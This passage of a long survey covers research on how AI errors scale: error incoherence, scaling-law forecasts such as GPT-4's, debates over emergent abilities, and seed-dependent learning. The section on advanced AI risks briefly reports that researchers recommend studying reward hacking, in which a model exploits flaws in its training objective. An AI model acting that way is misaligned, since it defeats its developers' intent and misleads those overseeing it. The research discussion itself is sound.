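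This clearly shows that small errors can build up over a long sequence of steps, but it is weaker evidence about goals. The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance comes from different starting points, not sampling. If those points surrounded the bottom of the bowl evenly, even a model that never moved would have almost no bias, because its end points would average out near the bottom. Low bias is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has learned the goal.

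The training data also contained only one goal, so the models had little opportunity to learn a different one. RobertM argues that the small models failed because they lacked ability, and that their failures are almost no evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue the wrong goal. Johnston thinks the result is some evidence that models learn the right goal before they become good at reaching it, but he is unsure how strong that evidence is.

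### Averaging several answers

Variance has a standard remedy. Averaging E independent answers to the same question divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged:

error = squared bias + variance / E

For the model in the table that is right 80% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the total error is 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40. With four answers it falls to 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, and with 32 to 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. More answers shrink only the second term, so the total can't fall below 0.08.

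Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as the formula predicts, and error-incoherence also fell.

Someone who needs a single answer can ask the model several times and take the most common one. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right about 94% of the time. But if a model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right, but reinforces a mistake it makes most of the time.

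Averaging is also hard to apply to agents. The paper notes that an agent's actions in the world are often irreversible and that its errors can accumulate. If five agents have already deleted different files, for example, the results can't be averaged. A person can still choose the best of five email drafts before any is sent. In software development, an operator can run several attempts in separate copies of a project and keep the one that passes the tests, as long as no attempt can affect anything outside its copy.

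### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

In ordinary language, an incoherent agent has muddled thoughts or works against itself. RobertM complains that the paper and its publicity switch between this meaning and the technical one. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly coherent. A commenter compared the problem to one in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which describes researchers naming a property of a program after a familiar human trait and then treating their results as discoveries about the trait.

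One of the paper's authors largely accepted the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The author added that the study had not measured how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The second omission matters for long tasks because an agent could follow one mistaken plan throughout each run but choose a different plan every time. Its errors would vary between runs, even though each run would look coherent on its own.

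Sohl-Dickstein later revised the blog post that accompanied the paper and apologised for it, saying it had been put together hastily. The researchers now use the term "error incoherence". The earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, still in the ICLR conference listing, describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract applies the word to their failures.

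Even with a clearer name, the measure would still combine failures with different causes. One response to the paper distinguishes three. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may never look for information that was one tool call away. Or it may have all the relevant information and still make a harmful choice, because its training prepared it poorly for that kind of situation.

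The response also proposes a way to tell them apart. Researchers could rerun failed tasks with the forgotten instruction repeated just before the decision, then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted through both changes would point to the training as the cause. The response predicts that forgotten instructions explain most of the scatter on long tasks, but it reports no results. The experiment would be worth doing because a high error-incoherence score alone doesn't show a developer what to fix.

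### From scattered errors to the risks of advanced AI

The paper suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The blog post's example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The researchers also divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink as models improve, while a badly chosen objective would remain a problem. They therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective. They did not test this prediction because they believe their own tasks had no serious flaws of this kind.

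They also offer a theoretical argument. A language model is a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step, and only a vanishingly small set of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. RobertM responds with Claude Opus 4.5's observation that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this is the point, because developers have to work hard for every useful property. But if the argument applies equally to every property, it gives no reason to expect that consistent pursuit of a goal, in particular, is something training will fail to produce.

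RobertM adds that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue difficult goals over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this work reduces total error but doesn't particularly push the remaining error toward bias or variance. He expects measured trends to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right in general, but this study's trend with model size is too mixed to support much of a prediction. The trend with length is much stronger, although it comes from models that were current in mid-2025, working on tasks with known answers.

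The revised blog post is more cautious on several of these points. It calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and says that variance dominates errors on "long" tasks, a change from "complex" tasks in the original. It also acknowledges that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but thinks this limitation makes them a poor basis for regulation. She worries about what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model's answers stay consistent with each other and pass the usual checks but gradually move away from reality. Where an up-to-date answer key exists, this drift would show up as growing bias. Her objection is stronger where no such key exists, because people could mistake consistent answers for correct ones.

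Kinne cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Those recalls suggest that the approval process missed problems, but not that the devices drifted afterwards. Kinne also founded a venture built around a method for detecting epistemic drift, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

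## Predicting GPT-4 and later models from smaller ones

A developer cannot sample a model's outputs before training it. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Tuning a model of that size by trial and error was impractical, so OpenAI trained much smaller models with the same methods and used them to forecast how GPT-4 would perform. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two such forecasts.

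The first prediction was of GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

The scaling law that OpenAI fitted was

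L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Some of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, and that C is measured in multiples of the smallest model's compute. The smallest model has a loss of 3.00, and models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times its compute have losses of 2.59, 2.26 and 2.00. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above c. A developer who trained these four models could fit the curve and predict a loss of 1.80 for a fifth model with 10,000 times the compute.

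OpenAI extrapolated much further, forecasting GPT-4's loss from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate.

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python functions. This time OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, using

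−average of ln(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 3 for one model and 2 for another with ten times the compute. The typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) has then risen from 5% to 14%, and the curve predicts 26% and 41% after two more tenfold increases. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers follow the same kind of curve, with the number of queries in place of compute.

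The formula works only for problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts, because ln 0 is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI reported that its forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

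OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, so it could not adjust them to fit the result. But small models could already solve these problems occasionally, which makes forecasting easier. OpenAI describes the accuracy of both forecasts in words and charts but gives no figure for the error. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" contains no forecast for professional exams, where the change was large. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

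### A task that reversed the trend

OpenAI also mentions a task on which simple extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a player had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and happened to win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because such a bet loses $85 on average.

The prompt begins with several solved examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every good bet in these examples wins and every bad one loses, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome. In the test question, the outcome doesn't match the odds.

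Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. One plausible explanation is that larger models were better at picking up the misleading pattern in the examples, until GPT-4 was good enough to apply the intended rule. But giving this explanation afterwards is much easier than predicting the size at which the reversal would happen.

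### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Forecasters often divide the problem into two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict a model's loss from its compute, then predict its score on a task from its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the second step, which can be written as

y = A exp(−γL) + B

where y is the score, L is the loss, and A, B and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. With A and γ positive, the score rises smoothly as the loss falls.

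Loss is a useful intermediate because models with equal loss tend to get similar scores, even if they differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. A forecaster can therefore combine results from many small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which this pattern held across changes in size, architecture and the way text is split into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same.

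The first step is much better supported than the second. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that scaling curves for loss have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their paper is mainly about tasks on which scores did not change as smoothly.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues list dozens of similar jumps in tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

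Flat results from smaller models can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed.

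The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. A forecast based on size alone would have ranked the models in the wrong order on these tasks.

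Wei and colleagues recognised that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick one option. They also couldn't tell from the improvements in loss when the scores would start to rise.

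Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main cause. Suppose an answer has n tokens, each with an independent probability p of being right. Then

share of answers entirely right = pⁿ

average number of wrong tokens = n(1 − p)

The table shows both results for an answer of 20 tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
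| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the share of correct answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. At 0.70, only 0.08% of answers would be entirely right, so a model would probably score zero on a 200-question test. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time before its score changes.

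This could explain much of the earlier example of three-digit addition (1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights). If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling of model size, the share of correct sums rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by 19 points and then 13, so it did not accelerate. (This is only a rough calculation, because some sums have four digits and GPT-3 often treats several digits as one token.)

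Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks with four GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they added more test problems, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced one of these metrics with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created artificial jumps in image models, for example by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a threshold.

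The artificial jumps prove that scoring alone can produce the pattern, but not that it produced every published case. The arithmetic evidence comes from only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many weights as the next. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those two metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Some readers drew stronger conclusions from their paper. CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described the earlier work as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

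### What the choice of metric leaves unexplained

A smoother metric helps with forecasting only if someone finds it in advance. CSET points out that researchers devised the alternative metrics after seeing the jumps. Even with a good metric, a small error in predicting it can become a larger error in the predicted score. For example, if an answer is correct only when all 20 of its tokens are right, a forecaster who predicts a probability of 0.95 per token when the true figure is 0.97 will expect 36% of answers to be correct instead of 54%.

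For many tasks, it isn't obvious what partial credit should measure. Counting wrong digits, for instance, is a poor measure of how close a sum is to the correct answer. If the answer is 4,200, then 9,200 has one wrong digit and is off by 5,000, while 4,199 has three wrong digits and is off by 1.

CSET gives a more serious example, a RAND Corporation trial that tested whether a language model helped people plan biological attacks. Groups with and without the model spent hundreds of hours planning. There may be a smooth metric that predicts when a future model would make a difference in such a trial, but nobody has an easy way to find it. The all-or-nothing result also matters most in practice, because a plan that almost works is much less dangerous than one that works.

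Some jumps remain even with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) examines models saved at different points in training. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and C-Eval, a similar test, performance improved noticeably only after the loss fell below a threshold. This was true for accuracy and for two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

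The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but the improvement didn't show any knowledge of the answers. A model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores 0.75 (lower is better), while one that is certain of a wrong option scores 2, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve, like the one for LaMDA, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an ability was developing gradually.

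*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also reports that small models trained with different seeds still fall into separate clusters of performance under a continuous metric. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Sharp changes also appear in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

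### How wrong options disrupt multiple-choice forecasts

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast, even though each answer is a single choice, and traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer options. They studied five families of openly available models on twelve benchmarks, following each question separately as compute increased.

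To score a model on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it might write next. She divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, then marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.004 and the three wrong ones 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. The correct option has half the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct option 0.02 and the others 0.05, 0.002 and 0.002. It gives the correct option five times as much probability as the small model did, but gets the question wrong because one wrong option has gained even more.

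On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

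The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This limits the remedy in the 2023 paper, whose three authors all worked on this one too, since a smoother metric can remove a jump and still be hard to predict.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a shift in probability between wrong options matters only when one of them is competing with the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability on the right option, the total on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The researchers did not test whether such forecasts would work.

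### Fine-tuning smaller models to find an ability early

If every existing model performs at chance level on a task, their scores contain no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to get around this by training small models further on examples of the task. They found that this fine-tuning made an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have shown it, and that with more examples it appeared in even weaker models.

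They describe the score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance level, and E is the loss below which the ability appears. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, they model this point as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants to fit. They fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit the curve, and then extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of when a model will have the ability without any fine-tuning.

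To test this, Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion weights. Almost all of these versions scored at or near chance on four benchmarks. They then compared the forecasts with results from versions of models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they forecast the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the loss at which it did.

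The researchers then left out the more capable of the small models to test how early they could forecast the ability with this method. The most capable model they needed for a successful forecast had used less compute than the first model with the ability, and the table shows how large the difference was.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
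| GSM8K | School maths | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

These ratios are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4's coding forecast. But OpenAI was predicting how much better a model would get at problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, whereas Snell and colleagues were predicting whether an ability would appear at all. Their task is harder and more relevant to an evaluator worried about a new dangerous ability.

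They also tried a harder coding benchmark, APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to test the forecast.

The method requires suitable training examples, often a few hundred or more, so it can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test. Fine-tuning may also be less informative about agents that have to combine many skills. The researchers don't know why the method works. It may speed up the development of an ability or only bring out one that the model already has.

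### How often scores follow a regular curve

Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that the second step, from loss to score, was regular enough to extrapolate for only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell at different points, jumped, varied too much, or showed no trend.

Minor choices by researchers could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. In a comparison of two training datasets, the one that looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

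The 39% describes a set of existing studies, not forecasting in general, and some of the apparent failures reflect how the researchers chose their models. One study showed no visible trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. A developer that keeps its training methods fixed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, may forecast more accurately. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, but it also describes forecasts of task scores as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

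*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The researchers trained the network on publicly available models. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families absent from its training data.

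This is an improvement for tasks where a model has already begun to make progress, but a low average error over 66 tasks could still include a large error on one of them. If accuracy has stayed at chance level so far, the token losses are the method's only indication that a change is coming.

### Forecasts and results in 2025 and 2026

Combining many tests can make progress look more regular. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which results across dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than results on individual tasks. Recent models have shown a similar pattern.

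Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model 13 months later would score about 166. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167.

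The same index also shows how a forecast can fail when the pace changes. Epoch found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 would have given about 153 for September 2026, 14 points too low. The index tracks progress against time rather than compute, so its trend includes the effects of higher spending and better training methods. A developer can't use it to predict what a particular model will be able to do.

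Scores on single benchmarks have been much less regular. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score at the benchmark's launch in March was 0.5%. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. A forecaster would therefore have had to predict both the model and the software around it. The rise isn't evidence of emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

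Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. CSET describes a competition in which forecasts from 2021 were far below the following year's results, though the next round was much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

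The alternative of extending a past trend gives different results depending on where the trend starts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

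For Claude Opus 4.5, the same page gives a length of 320 minutes (5.3 hours). Extending the three trends for a year from that point gives about 19, 37 and 92 hours. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts are above that limit, so METR will need longer tasks to find out which was closest.

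## Small language models trained from many random seeds

A scaling curve usually plots one trained model at each size, so it can't show how much the score depends on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to find out. On several tasks, models of the same size split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, even where a curve drawn from single models showed a sudden jump.

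### Counting and adding beyond the training length

In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and has to write every number from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum backwards, with hints that marked the position of each digit. An answer counted as correct only if every token was correct.

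At each size, the researchers trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition. They varied the size by adding either layers or attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different positions in the text. Each model could train within six hours on a single GPU.

At many model sizes, models did either well or badly on the longer problems, with few in between. Every single-layer counting model was almost perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60, so poor training alone does not explain the failures.

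To compare scaling curves, the researchers used a measure of how sudden an improvement is,

B = I / √[median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²]

where yᵢ is the score at the i-th size and I is the highest score minus the lowest (with a minus sign if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest). Scores of 0, 1, 2, 90 and 91 give B = 91, because the typical step is only 1 point. A steady climb from 0 to 91 over the same five sizes gives B = 4. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the most sudden curve of all, while seed 205 produced a nearly straight line.

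Models of different sizes have different numbers of initial weights, so using the same seed doesn't give them related starting points. The curve for seed 93 therefore shows a separate random draw at each size, and there is nothing special about the seed itself.

### Eight curves from the same probabilities

Suppose a model's chance of learning an ability is 20% at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one. A researcher trains one model of each size and plots the three results. If the results are independent, she could see any of eight curves.

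| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | What the curve seems to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 32% | A sudden jump at the large size |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 32% | A sudden jump at the medium size |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 8% | No ability at any size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 8% | The ability at every size |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 8% | An ability that appears and then vanishes |
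| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | 8% | A dip in the middle |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | 2% | An ability lost at the large size |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | 2% | An ability lost at the medium size |

She has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump, although the underlying probability rises by the same 30 points with each increase in size. If two research teams run this experiment and both see a clean jump, they will disagree half the time about the size at which it happens. None of the eight possible curves shows the steady rise from 20% to 80%. She would need many models of each size to see it, and even with ten, the standard error of an estimate near 50% is about 16 points.

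The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score rose sharply at a certain model size. The average score, the share of models above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those models rose more gradually, except between two and three layers.

That exception may be a real threshold. Highly successful addition models first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. On the counting task, no single-layer model succeeded, however wide it was. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeed only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trains one model per size will probably place the threshold too high. For example, at a size where 20% of models succeed, she would have an 80% chance of missing the ability.

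A changing success rate can also make larger models look worse. When the researchers widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. If P is the share of models that succeed, and a and f are the average scores of successful and failed models, then

average score = P × a + (1 − P) × f

Suppose failed models always score zero. If the share of models that succeed falls from 60% to 40% while their average score rises from 80% to 90%, the average across all models drops from 48% to 36%. Something like this happened in the counting task, where the successful models kept improving with width but became rarer over some range of widths. Reversals in larger models, such as the one on Hindsight Neglect, might have a similar cause, but a counting task can't establish that.

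### Why the two groups are not an effect of scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate small differences, so the two groups might have been quite similar. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, taking the largest loss on any single token in each answer and averaging it over all the answers. If the models had differed only slightly, their losses would have formed one cluster. The losses of the addition models still formed two clusters. The split was less clear for counting, because the losses of the failed models were more spread out.

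They used the largest loss because one mistake in a long answer has little effect on the average. Suppose a model gives 39 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is 0.12 and its largest is 4.6. For a model that gives all 40 tokens a probability of 0.99, both are 0.01. Using the largest loss emphasises failures but doesn't create a jump, because it still changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

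### Retraining part of Qwen2.5

Training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model again on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. They did this with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture.

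With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. At 10%, the loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. In a statistical test, the probability of seeing such a split in the MMLU loss if there were only one cluster was below 0.001.

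Guessing among four options gives a score of 25%, so a score near zero means a model usually fails to give a valid answer. The split mostly reflects whether a model has learned to answer in the required format, and much less what it knows.

A larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored around 25% or higher every time with the 10% mixture. This fits the idea that larger models succeed more reliably, but the larger model was also trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

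The biggest limitation is that the experiment retrains part of a model that already had the ability. All 80 models started with the same pretrained weights outside the retrained part. The results show that relearning outcomes can split into two groups in a real language model, but not how often models trained from scratch would have the ability.

Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch on a simpler task, turning English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of the 80 models with six layers, most got every test question right, but some got every one wrong. Models can therefore do equally well on familiar examples even though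 they have learned different rules.

### Abilities that appear at random points in training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. There were ten models of each size, most of them trained by van der Wal and colleagues. Starting weights and data order changed together, so the results can't separate their effects.

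One test prompt contained a short sequence and then the same sequence again without its last token. A model passed if it gave the missing token the highest probability. All ten models passed at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some never passed at the smaller sizes. The training step at which models first passed varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. Trends were similar on three other prompts, which included tasks such as continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

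In the individual training runs plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then shot up between two saved versions of the model. These versions are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1% of the 143,000 training steps but covers about 2 billion tokens, so the change could be gradual on a finer scale.

Passing one prompt is also a narrow definition of an ability. The researchers found that models learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times. Their comparison of several copying prompts included only models that solved all of them, which left seven of the ten largest. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, by the Wilson interval.

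### Copying an attention pattern into an earlier model

An attention head's attention pattern is how it divides its attention among the positions in the text, which determines how much information it takes from each. Baherwani and colleagues found that some patterns changed at the same moment as the ability appeared. These heads had spread their attention fairly evenly, but afterwards one focused on the token just before each position and another on the token the model needed to copy.

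*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how such heads work together. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, one head helps find the earlier "A", and a second head attends to the token that followed it. The model then predicts "B". Researchers call this combination an induction head.

To test whether the attention patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues took a model's last saved version that failed a prompt and its first that passed. They ran the earlier version on the prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the later version's. They then took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their patterns together, and the earlier version recovered most of the later version's performance. It could evidently already use the information once it attended to the right part of the prompt.

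This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two changes, because the researchers altered only the attention patterns. But they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the result may not hold for other prompts. In the seven largest models that solved several copying prompts, the most important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random. In one model the overlap was only 7%.

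A toy task helps explain why the change is sudden. The researchers gave small models 16 random bits and had them predict new ones. Each new bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. A model that attends to only two of the three does no better than guessing, so it gets little benefit until it finds all three. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model found another set. The order in which it found the sets varied with the seed. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right positions, it learned the task almost immediately.

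Longer inputs made the right positions harder to find, and extra attention heads made them easier to find. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find a useful pattern. This could plausibly explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier, although the Pythia models also differ in other ways.

An emergent ability can therefore vary randomly from one training seed to another and still have an understandable cause. Nobody could have named the step at which a 70-million-weight Pythia model would learn to copy before training it, but after training ten, researchers can estimate how many further models would learn to copy and identify the attention patterns that make the difference. The training seed helps determine the result, much as the sampling seed does for a single answer, but someone has to run the computation to find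 out what the result is.

### Whether internals give early warning

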